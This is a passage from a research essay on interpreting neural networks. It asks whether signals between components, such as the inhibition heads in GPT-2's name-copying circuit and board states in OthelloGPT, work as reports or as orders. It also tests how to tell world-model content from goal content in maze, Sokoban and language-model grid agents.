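GPT-2 small, released in 2019, has 124 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, also has an inhibition head that reaches a mover head mainly through one component. Franco and colleagues traced the same task in Gemma-2 2B, a newer model with about 2 billion parameters. Gemma's circuit for a typical sentence had 87 components, about as many as in GPT-2 small, but 215 connections instead of 154. Only 31% of the signals in Gemma's circuit had a short description that passed a statistical check, compared with 63% in GPT-2 small.

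*Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) lists candidate mover and inhibition heads in three models, each with about a billion active parameters. One mover candidate stands out in Pythia 1B, while several heads share the role in OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B. As the title indicates, a head with the right attention pattern may not be what makes the model succeed.

In *Architecture, Not Scale*, Venkatesh (2026) removed heads from models with up to 7 billion parameters. Removing one head from Qwen2.5-7B eliminated 89.6% of the preference for the correct name, while removing three from Pythia-6.9B eliminated 80%. Venkatesh attributes the difference to Qwen's design, in which groups of heads share keys and values for efficiency. But the crucial head in Qwen2.5-7B is in the first layer, so it is unlikely to be a mover head that acts on an inhibition signal. These experiments show which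 heads matter but don't identify the signals that pass between them.

### The tests, one at a time

None of these researchers used the tests for indicative and imperative content, so the verdicts below are an interpretation of their results, not their findings. Here, the duplicate signal is what the duplicate-token heads write for the inhibition heads, and the inhibition signal is what the inhibition heads write for the mover heads. These names are not evidence that the first signal describes and the second directs, although they suggest it.

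Lewis's test concerns what the receiver takes into account besides the signal. The duplicate-token heads have little discretion as senders, since they attend strongly to an earlier copy of the current token even in random text. The inhibition heads have more discretion. They read the duplicate signal mainly through their values, so they pass it on in proportion to how much they attend to it, and their attention depends on where they are in the text. In ordinary web pages, Merullo and colleagues found them active when the next item in a series was due, such as after "serotonin, dopamine, and". The same duplicate signal can therefore have a large effect at one point in a text and none at another, which makes it indicative. It is uncertain how much discretion the inhibition heads have, because Wang and colleagues could not explain what determines their attention.

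The mover heads have a narrower kind of discretion. Suppose an inhibition head adds a vector $s$ to the stream at the word "to". Apart from the network's rescaling of the stream, this changes a mover head's score for position $j$ by

$$s^\top W_{QK}\, x_j .$$

The change depends on the signal and on the vector at position $j$, but on nothing else at the word "to". The vectors at the two names can't depend on later words, because GPT-2's heads only read from the current position and earlier ones. So once the model has read "John and Mary", a given inhibition signal favors the same name however the sentence continues. If the signal favors "Mary" by 2 points, another component can outweigh it by favoring "John" by 3, but it can't make the signal itself favor "John". The inhibition heads use more of the context than the signal's effect depends on, so by Lewis's test the inhibition signal looks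 imperative.

That verdict depends on treating the act as attending to one of the two places. If the act is instead predicting a particular word, a mover head's response to the same signal varies with the names in the sentence, and the signal counts as indicative. This alternative isn't very convincing, because "bring me the second book on the shelf" is still an order even though it leads people to fetch different books from different shelves.

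Huttegger's test, applied informally, supports the obvious conclusion. The inhibition heads determine when a repetition matters, and the mover heads only look up a name and copy it. But the inhibition heads do less than this suggests, since most of the information about position is already computed when it reaches them. The formal version of the test yields no result for components trained with a prediction loss.

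Zollman's criterion can't separate report from order in the sentences that Wang and colleagues used. Each sentence repeats one name, and the other name is always correct, so a signal that perfectly identifies the state also perfectly identifies the act. More varied text separates them better. A repeated word often needs no inhibition, so the duplicate signal carries more information about the state than about the act. Conversely, "dopamine" in the list above has occurred only once, yet the inhibition heads attend to it. If they write the same signal there as for a repeated name, one signal covers two states that require the same act, which is typical of an order. However, merging both states into "this item has already had its turn" would make the signal a report again.

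The share of uncertainty that a signal removes gives different verdicts depending on how one describes the states and acts. Wang and colleagues drew names from a list of 100. Suppose that all ordered pairs of different names are equally likely, that either name is equally likely to be the repeated one, and that the inhibition signal gives only the repeated name's place. There are then 19,800 possible cases, or about 14.3 bits of uncertainty, and the signal removes one bit:

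| State | Act | Share removed for the state | Share removed for the act | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place of the repeated name | Place the mover attends to | 100% | 100% | Tie |
| Place and both names | Place the mover attends to | 7% | 100% | Imperative |
| Place of the repeated name | Word it promotes | 100% | 0% | Indicative |
| Place and both names | Word it promotes | 7% | 0% | Indicative |

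The second row counts states separately even when they call for the same act, as with the leopard and the hyena, so it supports the obvious verdict less than it may seem to. Nobody has published the probabilities needed to make this comparison for the duplicate signal.

Functional content assigns each signal a state. The duplicate signal means roughly "this word has occurred before". When the inhibition signal turns attention away from the first name, it means "the first name is the repeated one", because that is the state in which turning away works better than choosing a name without the signal. These contents let us call the inhibition signal false when Merullo and colleagues force head 8.10 to write the wrong value, but they don't show whether the signal is a report or an order.

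### What the interventions leave open

Merullo and colleagues separated the state from the act by setting the inhibition signal themselves, and the mover head followed the signal instead of the sentence. They also added the duplicate signal at one name or the other, and this changed the name that head 9.9 avoided. These results don't show that the signals are commands, because a false report would have had the same effect.

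The lists of objects give a stronger reason to call the inhibition signal an order. In these tests, one setting of the channel corresponds to attending to one place in the list. With eight objects, it is simpler to read such a setting as the order "attend to the fourth" than as a report that the other seven have already come up again. The mover head's response is also fixed for a given opening of the sentence, which supports the same reading.

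However, the inhibition signal contains much the same information about position as the duplicate signal. If "the first name is the repeated one" is a good translation when the duplicate-token heads write it, copying that information to another place in the stream doesn't obviously turn it into a command. The verdict that the duplicate signal is a report and the inhibition signal is an order may also reflect only the inhibition heads' place in the chain. When only the middle component in a chain of three has discretion, Lewis's test classifies any signal that component receives as a report and any signal it sends as an order.

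The label "second item in a parallel pair" is weak evidence for the descriptive reading. Franco and colleagues produced the labels by having a language model describe the contexts in which each signal was strong, a method that would yield a description even if the signal were an instruction. They regard the labels as only suggestive.

The duplicate signal is also not clearly a report. Its known readers in this circuit all use it to avoid a name, much as Millikan's bees use a mark on their map only to fly to nectar. Its discretionary use makes it more plausible that the signal is descriptive, but a reader that favored repeated words because of the same signal would be much better evidence. The inhibition signal is hard to defend as a pure report to 9.9, because 9.9's response leaves so little room for other goals. It could be a pure order or a pushmi-pullyu representation that means both "the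 first name is the repeated one" and "attend to the other".

### An experiment that would decide

Separating these readings requires a test in which the same repetition calls for opposite acts. A researcher could start each prompt with several completed sentences as examples and end it with the same unfinished sentence about John and Mary. In one version, the right name in the examples is always the one that occurs once, as in the original task, and in the other it is always the repeated one. The examples have to come first because only earlier text can change the vectors at the two names and so allow head 9.9 to respond differently to the same signal.

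The researcher would record what the inhibition heads write under each task. Then, in a local edit, the researcher would add the same inhibition signal to 9.9's query under both tasks, at a strength the model normally produces, because an exaggerated signal could drown out everything else that 9.9 reads. The possible results would support different readings:

| What the inhibition heads write | Name that 9.9 favors, given the same signal | Reading of the inhibition signal |
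|---|---|---|
| The same under both tasks | Changes with the task | Report |
| Changes with the task, or stops | The same under both tasks | Order |
| The same under both tasks | The same under both tasks | Pushmi-pullyu |

In the last case, the model could solve the reversed task only if other components overrode the signal. The experiment requires a model that can do both tasks, and GPT-2 small may not learn the reversed one from a few examples. If it can't, the researcher would first have to find the corresponding heads in a larger model and confirm by intervention that they perform the same function.

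## From instructions between components to the goals of the whole network

If the experiment with reversed examples showed that the inhibition signal in GPT-2 is an order, the model could be using that order to complete a sentence correctly, to complete it wrongly on purpose, or just to get information about the text. When people turn their heads to the left, their neck muscles follow a command, but the purpose may only be to see what is there. An order between components can likewise be a step in working out a description.

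An indicative signal can also work as a goal. An agent might play many short games, each with a red ball and a blue ball. Only one color earns a reward in each game, a sign at the start shows which, and the agent always heads for that ball. An activation $r$ records the color on the sign. The writer of $r$ responds only to the sign, while the readers of $r$ combine it with the positions of the balls, so by Lewis's test $r$ is a report that, for example, "red earns the reward in this game". But $r$ also determines which outcome the agent's moves bring about, wherever the balls are, which is what goal content does. The same is often true in language models, where a description of what the user has asked for can determine what the model goes on to do.

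Classifying a signal as a report or an order therefore does not show whether it has world-model content or goal content. To find out, a researcher has to vary the state of the world and the goal independently.

### Varying the world and the goal separately

The smallest such experiment has two states of the world and two goals. A prize lies at the left or right end of a corridor, and an instruction tells the agent either to fetch the prize or to avoid it by going to the other end. All four combinations are equally common. The table shows when four kinds of internal state would be on, if the agent had them:

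| Prize | Instruction | Correct move | World-model state: "prize on the left" | Goal state: "fetch" | Pushmi-pullyu state: "prize on the left, go left" | Order: "go left" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Fetch | Left | On | On | On | On |
| Left | Avoid | Right | On | Off | On | Off |
| Right | Fetch | Right | Off | On | Off | Off |
| Right | Avoid | Left | Off | Off | Off | On |

The world-model state follows the prize and ignores the instruction, and the goal state does the reverse. The order follows neither alone, only the combination that makes "left" correct. The pushmi-pullyu state is on in the same cases as the world-model state, so a probe could not tell them apart. They differ in their effects, which a researcher can find by holding each state on in all four cases:

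| Prize | Instruction | Move with the world-model state held on | Move with the goal state held on | Move with the pushmi-pullyu state or the order held on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Fetch | Left | Left | Left |
| Left | Avoid | Right | Left | Left |
| Right | Fetch | Left | Right | Left |
| Right | Avoid | Right | Right | Left |

If the agent's moves now depend only on the instruction, the researcher has held the agent's picture of the world constant. If they depend only on where the prize is, the researcher has held the goal constant. A pushmi-pullyu state always pairs the same description of the world with the same action. It pushes the agent to the left every time, so another component has to override it when the instruction is to avoid a prize on the left.

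Under Papineau's criterion, a representation is decoupled if the response to it changes with the motive. This criterion corresponds to the world-model column. The goal column applies the same idea to motives, where the test is whether the response changes with the facts.

Real activations vary by degree, but the design can handle that. Let $w$ be 1 when the prize is on the left and −1 when it is on the right, and let $g$ be 1 for "fetch" and −1 for "avoid". The average strength of any activation in the four cases can then be written as

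$$x = m + a\,w + b\,g + c\,wg,$$

where $m$ is the overall average, $a$ measures how far the activation follows the world, $b$ how far it follows the goal, and $c$ how far it follows the correct move. Suppose the four strengths, in the order of the tables, are 3, 1, −1 and −3. Then $a = 2$, $b = 1$, and $m$ and $c$ are 0. This activation mostly follows the prize, but partly follows the instruction as well.

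Such mixtures may be common. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that language models encode belief, intent, truthfulness and instruction-following in overlapping features, with no separate machinery for each. If that is right, a researcher would find few directions with only one large coefficient. The distinction could still be useful, though, because a reader could respond to a combination of directions in which the instruction cancels out.

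Requiring world-model content to be completely independent of the goal would also be too strict. Baker and colleagues point out that wall texture, which is useless to a rat in a maze, becomes useful if the rat wants to climb out. Similarly, a network may compute a fact only when its task requires it. The world-model state may therefore be weak or absent under some goals, but whenever it is present, it should track the same fact.

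The activation $r$ from the game with two balls shows that the result also depends on which goals the researcher varies. If the researcher varies only whether the agent should fetch the red ball or the blue one, $r$ behaves like a goal state. If the researcher also teaches the agent to avoid the rewarded ball on request, the request reverses the effect of $r$, and $r$ behaves like a representation of a fact about the game. Both results are correct, so anyone who claims that a state has goal content should specify the range of goals they compared.

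### Why successful steering is not enough

Researchers often support a claim about a network's goal by steering the network until it behaves as if it had a different one. The corridor shows why this is weak evidence. Suppose a researcher reverses the world-model state in every case instead of holding it on. An agent that should fetch the prize goes to the empty end, and an agent that should avoid the prize walks up to it, so all four moves reverse. Reversing the goal state instead has the same effect, so the researcher can't tell from the moves which state was reversed. Holding a state at one value separates the two, because the researcher can then see which of the two conditions still affects the moves.

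Most steering experiments use only one goal, so researchers can't tell whether a state is a world-model state, a pushmi-pullyu state or an order, even by holding it fixed. If "fetch" is the only instruction, turning on any of the three sends the agent left.

A similar problem arises when the supposed belief already contains the act, which for a language model is predicting the next token. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) looks in language models for a belief state, a set of probabilities for the hidden condition of whatever process is generating the text. The paper tests whether editing this state changes the model's output as the new belief would require. But part of the state corresponds directly to predictions of the next token, so an edit could work through that part alone. The paper therefore also steers the belief in a direction that leaves the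 next-token prediction unchanged, and reports that this direction has a special effect on the model's representations. This control helps to separate a belief from an instruction to produce a particular word.

### Board states in Othello networks

The best-known evidence for a world model inside a transformer comes from Othello, a game in which two players place discs on a 64-square board and flip each other's discs. OthelloGPT, a network with 25 million parameters, learned to predict legal moves from lists of moves, with no access to the board or the rules.

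*Emergent World Representations* (2022) trained probes to read from the network's activations whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of only 1.7%. As Goldstein and Levinstein explain, such accuracy doesn't show that the network represents the board. The activations might contain only the list of moves, and a probe that had learned the rules could work out the board from that. The 2022 paper therefore also edited the activations to match a different board, and the network's predictions changed to moves that would be legal there.

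The probes in that study had to be nonlinear. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that a linear probe works well if it classifies each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the point of view of the player whose turn it is. The network encodes the board this way, so a disc that stays black switches between "mine" and "yours" with every move. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) retested the hypothesis on seven kinds of language model, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, and reports more direct evidence for it.

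These board states clearly track the actual game, and the network uses them. According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), the network first updates its record of the board and then uses it to predict legal moves. How one square affects the prediction depends on what is on the others, because a disc makes a move legal only as part of a line. By Lewis's test, the components that read a square's state therefore have discretion, and the state is a report.

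But every reader uses the board for a single purpose, listing legal moves. The experiments therefore cover only half of the two-by-two design and can't rule out that the states are as closely tied to that purpose as the nectar marks on a bee's inner map. The code also suits the task, because with "mine" and "yours" the same rule for legal moves works for both players. Researchers could fill the gap by training the network to list illegal moves whenever a special token comes first. If the board directions stayed the same and editing a square now changed which moves the network listed as illegal, the states would meet the standard for world-model content.

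### Target-tracking channels in a maze

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a network that moves a mouse through a maze to a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always in the top-right 5 × 5 squares. When the cheese is elsewhere, the network sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top right. In about 5,000 mazes where the two routes separate, the network reached the cheese 71.4% of the time. Three distances, including the number of steps to the cheese, predicted the outcome with 82.4% accuracy.

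About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of numbers that maps onto the maze. Mini and colleagues found by eye that 11 of the channels are active where the cheese is. To test this, they replaced these channels' activations with those from another maze. The most likely move at the point where the routes separate changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place.

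They could also redirect the mouse by setting just one of the 32,768 activations to a high value, which often sent it to the corresponding part of the maze. They measured this by the typical probability of each step along the direct route to the chosen square. In mazes of 13 × 13 squares, this averaged 0.647 with an edit to one channel and 0.695 with edits to all eleven. Moving the actual cheese worked better still, so the network must also track the cheese in other ways.

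Mini and colleagues call these channels goal representations. In the terms of the two-by-two design, they represent where a goal object is. They follow the cheese, and editing them makes the network behave as if the cheese were somewhere else. Another experiment supports this reading. The researchers subtracted the difference between the network's activations with and without the cheese, which made the mouse much less likely to go for it. This seems mostly to have hidden the cheese from the network rather than weakened a desire for it. The resulting moves were often the same as when the researchers took the cheese out of the maze. The subtraction also worked in a second maze only if the cheese was within about two squares of its position in the first, whereas a weaker desire for cheese should not depend on where the cheese is.

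The pattern that drew the mouse to the top right is a better candidate for goal content. Mini and colleagues suggest that the network tracks how much priority to give that corner, and that adding the pattern raises the priority. However, they obtained the pattern by comparing a maze with a copy whose layout made the extreme top-right square reachable, so it could instead mean "there is a way through to the corner". That would also draw the mouse there if the network already tends to send it to that corner. Subtracting the pattern did not make the mouse less likely to go there, which neither reading readily explains.

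The network receives no instruction, and whether it goes to the cheese or the corner depends on the maze, so a researcher can't give it a different goal without changing the maze. This leaves open whether the cheese channels are plain reports or pushmi-pullyu states that mean "cheese here, come here".

### Plans in Sokoban agents

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto marked targets in a walled grid. Boxes can't be pulled, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examines a network that learned the game by trial and error on an 8 × 8 grid with four boxes. The network had no built-in model of what its moves would do.

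Bush and colleagues trained linear probes to predict, for every square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Probes that used the network's activations did far better than probes that used only the picture of the board. Together, the predictions for all the squares usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The network extended these routes forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and it replaced routes that turned out to be blocked. The researchers could steer the agent by editing the routes.

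In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out part of the mechanism in such a network. A high activation at a square in one of its "path channels" means that a box on that square will be pushed in that channel's direction. The weights that connect the channels encode how each push changes a box's position, and they extend the route one square at a time. Obstacles produce negative values that spread back along the route and erase its last few steps, which lets another route take over.

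These states are more like orders than beliefs. An activation that stands for "push the box on this square to the left" describes the agent's own future, and it is accurate because it helps to bring that future about. But it doesn't represent a goal, because the plan changes with every arrangement of walls and boxes, whereas a goal state should stay the same. The constant goal is that boxes should end up on targets, and neither study varied it. Nothing in the path channels has to represent this goal, because the weights always extend routes backward from targets rather than from other places, such as empty corners.

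In these agents, the weights contain both the goal and facts about the world that are the same in every puzzle, such as what each push does. So it would be wrong to assume that a network keeps its beliefs in activations and its goals in weights.

### Beliefs and values in language model agents

Researchers can give a language model a new goal in a sentence, so the design should be easiest to complete with language models. Two studies from 2026 estimate a model's beliefs separately from its goals. In both, gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, moves through a grid of walls and open squares presented as text.

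Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, used probes to decode a rough map of the grid from the model's activations. They judged each move against both that map and the real grid. On average, 82.5% of moves were optimal for the decoded map, and 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real grid were right according to the map. They conclude that many failures come from an inaccurate internal map, not from a failure to pursue the goal. Some of this agreement is probably chance, because two of the four possible moves are often equally good in a grid with few walls. In maze-like grids with only one route, the figure fell to 37.4%.

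The location of the square labelled "goal" on the map is a fact about the grid, and the model would need that information even if its task were to avoid the square. Rotating the grids or swapping the start and goal squares made no significant difference to the model's performance, but these manipulations also change only the grid, not the task. The missing condition, in which the task changes, would take only one more prompt, such as an instruction to stay as far from the goal square as possible.

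Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, estimated beliefs with similar probes and values from the model's choices. Their method, inverse reinforcement learning, assigns each state the value that would make the model's moves most likely. If $q$ is the decoded belief and $g(s,a)$ is the value of the state that move $a$ leads to from state $s$, the belief-action gap for the chosen move is

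$$R = \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}_{s\sim q}\,[g(s,a')] - \mathbb{E}_{s\sim q}\,[g(s,a)].$$

Suppose the decoded belief gives state 1 a probability of 0.8 and state 2 a probability of 0.2. Moving left is worth 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 2, and moving right is worth 0 in state 1 and 1 in state 2. The expected value is 0.8 for left and 0.2 for right, so a model that moves right has a gap of 0.6.

Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap was 0.467 when the model had to answer at once and 0.268 after it had reasoned, so its moves became more consistent with the inferred values. However, the decoded beliefs became less precise. For states that the probes had not seen in training, the probes identified the model's exact position on the grid 34.8% of the time before the reasoning and 13.1% after it.

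This separates two estimates, but they may not correspond to two states inside the model. Okcu and colleagues fitted the values to the moves, so the values summarize whatever made those moves more likely. The fitted values also predicted the moves poorly, with 29.2% correct before reasoning and 45.2% after, compared with 25% for guessing. Because the layout and the task stayed the same, the results don't show which part of the inferred values would change with a different goal.

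Steering was of little help in either study. Okcu and colleagues added a direction associated with a particular move to the activations just before the answer. The model switched to that move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as with a random direction. Adding a sentence to the model's reasoning worked far better. When the sentence declared the model's second choice to be correct, the model switched in every case where it had given its eventual move a probability below 0.7, and in 62.5% of cases where that probability was at least 0.95. But the sentence could have worked either as information about the grid or as an instruction, and the result doesn't show which. Arghal and colleagues changed the model's moves by replacing activations only when they replaced them in all layers at once. Okcu and colleagues note that failed edits do not prove that the model doesn't use the information, since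 other edits might succeed.

### Standards for beliefs, and for goals

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four requirements, each a matter of degree, for calling an internal state of a language model belief-like. Accuracy requires the state to be mostly correct on questions the model should get right. Coherence requires it to respect logical relations between claims and to stay the same when a claim is reworded. Uniformity requires the model to use the same code for truth across subjects. Use requires the state to help determine the model's output in the way a belief would.

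No single requirement is enough. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein retested a probe that had classified sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France" as true or false with over 80% accuracy. After they added sentences containing "not", its accuracy on common facts fell to 40–60%, depending on the layer and the training method. Coherence alone is too easy to satisfy, because properties other than truth, such as "most Westerners believe this", also follow the rules of logic fairly well.

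The use requirement matters most for telling beliefs from goals, but Herrmann and Levinstein admit that it is hard to test. True beliefs help a model whose goal is to inform people and also one whose goal is to deceive them, though the two will write very different things. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest checking whether performance gets worse when a researcher changes the state from true to false. They cite an experiment by Marks and Tegmark that asks a model whether a statement is true while shifting the statement's representation from true to false or back. But the same errors would appear if the change gave an honest model the goal of answering wrongly. To rule this out, a researcher could also ask the model for the wrong answer, and hold the state at "true" under both requests. If the state is a belief, the model should answer "true" when asked for the right answer and "false" when asked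 for the wrong one, whatever the statement.

Goals could have counterparts to all four standards, though one of them changes its direction:

| Standard | For a belief | For a goal |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The state matches the facts | Outcomes come to match the state, when the network is able to bring them about |
| Coherence | Related statements get compatible answers | Choices among outcomes are consistent and survive rephrasing |
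| Uniformity | One code for truth in many subjects | One code for the same aim in many kinds of situation |
| Use | Effect on output changes with the goal | Effect on output changes with the facts |

Accuracy has the weakest counterpart for goals. Researchers can check a belief against the facts, but a network's failure to achieve a goal doesn't make the goal wrong. They would have to distinguish failures caused by lack of ability from other failures, which is difficult even in a simple grid.

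Testing for coherence and uniformity requires evidence from many choices. Herrmann and Levinstein doubted in 2024 that language models had stable preferences, because their behavior was so limited. Goldstein and Levinstein reached a similar conclusion about desires. They argue that a system has beliefs and desires only if it has stable dispositions to act, and they found language models' behavior in games suggestive but not decisive. Agents that make thousands of moves now provide more evidence, but the belief-action study shows that such evidence can fit even a simple set of values only loosely. The use standard is the most practical for now, since a researcher can apply it with a few prompts and one intervention.

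### Goals that no component sends

All of these tests look for a state that varies with the goal, but a network might pursue a goal without such a state. Viera makes a related argument about the body clock of mammals in *Representation Without Informative Signalling*.

The clock is a small region of the brain, the suprachiasmatic nucleus, whose cells together keep a rhythm of about 24 hours. Parts of it control particular activities, such as production of the hormone melatonin. When one of these parts reaches the active phase of its cycle, it releases a fixed mixture of chemicals, and its target starts a fixed response. If the seasons change or food becomes available at a different hour, the clock sends the same output at a different time, so a given output can occur at many times of day. The clock as a whole has information about the time, but according to Viera it doesn't pass that information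 on.

Viera compares two parents whose children can't keep track of time. One, the broadcaster, calls out "It's 7:30!" and leaves the children to work out what to do. The other, the conductor, watches the clock and calls "School!" at the right moment. Both get the children to school, but only the broadcaster sends information about the time. The body clock works like the conductor. Viera argues that it still represents the time of day, because nothing else explains why so many different activities happen when they should. Damaging the clock disrupts nearly all of these activities, and shifting it shifts them together. Viera concludes that control is what matters for representation, and that control requires informative signals only when a receiver has several responses to choose from.

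A goal could likewise control a network's outputs without any component sending it. Take two tiny networks for the corridor. The input $x$ is 1 if the prize is on the left and −1 if it is on the right, and an output of 1 means "go left". One network computes

$$y = vx,$$

where $v$ is a weight that training has set to 1. The other computes $y = gx$, where $g$ is an activation that is 1 for "fetch" and −1 for "avoid". While $g$ is 1, the two networks behave identically. But the first has no activation that varies with the goal, so a probe for the goal would find nothing, although the network fetches the prize every time. Measures of information give the same answer. A signal that is always the same leaves no uncertainty about which signal will occur, so $H(M) = 0$ and it can't carry information about anything.

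A defender of sender-receiver analysis could reply that the body clock does send meaningful signals. Its outputs could be orders, such as "produce melatonin", which also imply that conditions are right for sleep. Viera accepts that this reading is possible but points out that such orders still contain nothing about the time. Similarly, the Sokoban agents' path channels may carry many orders to push boxes without any signal that means "boxes belong on targets".

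Another reply is to look for the missing signals inside the clock, between the cells that keep time and the cells that produce the outputs. Viera answers that no part of the clock has the information alone, and that neighboring cells can synchronize without signaling the time. Viera acknowledges that this answer depends on details biologists are still working out. The reply fails for the network that computes $vx$, because that network contains only one weight.

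However, the clock can carry information about the time because its state changes through the day, whereas the weights of a trained network don't change while it runs. The weights carry information about the goal only in the sense that training with a different reward would have produced different weights. Viera's argument therefore supports the claim that a network can have a goal without signaling it better than it supports the claim that the network's weights represent the goal. One could treat the weights as a message from training to the running network, much as Godfrey-Smith treats the genome as a memory that the cell reads, but then the signal would no longer pass between components.

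Viera's condition also limits how much of a language model's goal can stay in the weights. The same weights have to serve whatever the prompt asks for, so the components have many possible responses. If four tasks are equally likely and each calls for a different response to the same text, two bits about the task must reach the components that determine the output. A goal set by the prompt must therefore pass through the activations, where the two-by-two design can detect it.

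A tendency that is the same under every prompt doesn't need its own activation. Arghal and colleagues put a useless key into some of their grids. The model picked it up in only 17% of runs, but 75% of its wrong moves were toward the key. When one of two equally short routes passed over a key, the model collected it in 67.3% of runs. They suggest that the prompt's goal may conflict with associations from training, since keys usually mean progress in games. The model needs an activation that registers the key, but the attraction could lie in how later weights respond to keys.

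To find a goal of this kind, a researcher has to compare networks instead of activations. Mini and colleagues had access to 15 maze networks, each trained with the cheese in a corner of a different size. The two with the smallest corners never went after cheese outside the top-right 5 × 5 squares, while the others did, so training had changed what the networks pursued. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also varies the goal through training, teaching agents to pursue one object or two different objects in succession, and examines how an agent's training history predicts its behavior in new settings.

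Stitching could show where in the weights such a goal lies. A researcher could train two copies of a maze network, one to reach the cheese and the other to avoid it, then connect the early layers of one copy to the later layers of the other. If the stitched network pursued the goal of whichever copy supplied its later layers, while its early layers still tracked the cheese, the goal would lie in how the later layers respond to signals rather than in any signal they receive.
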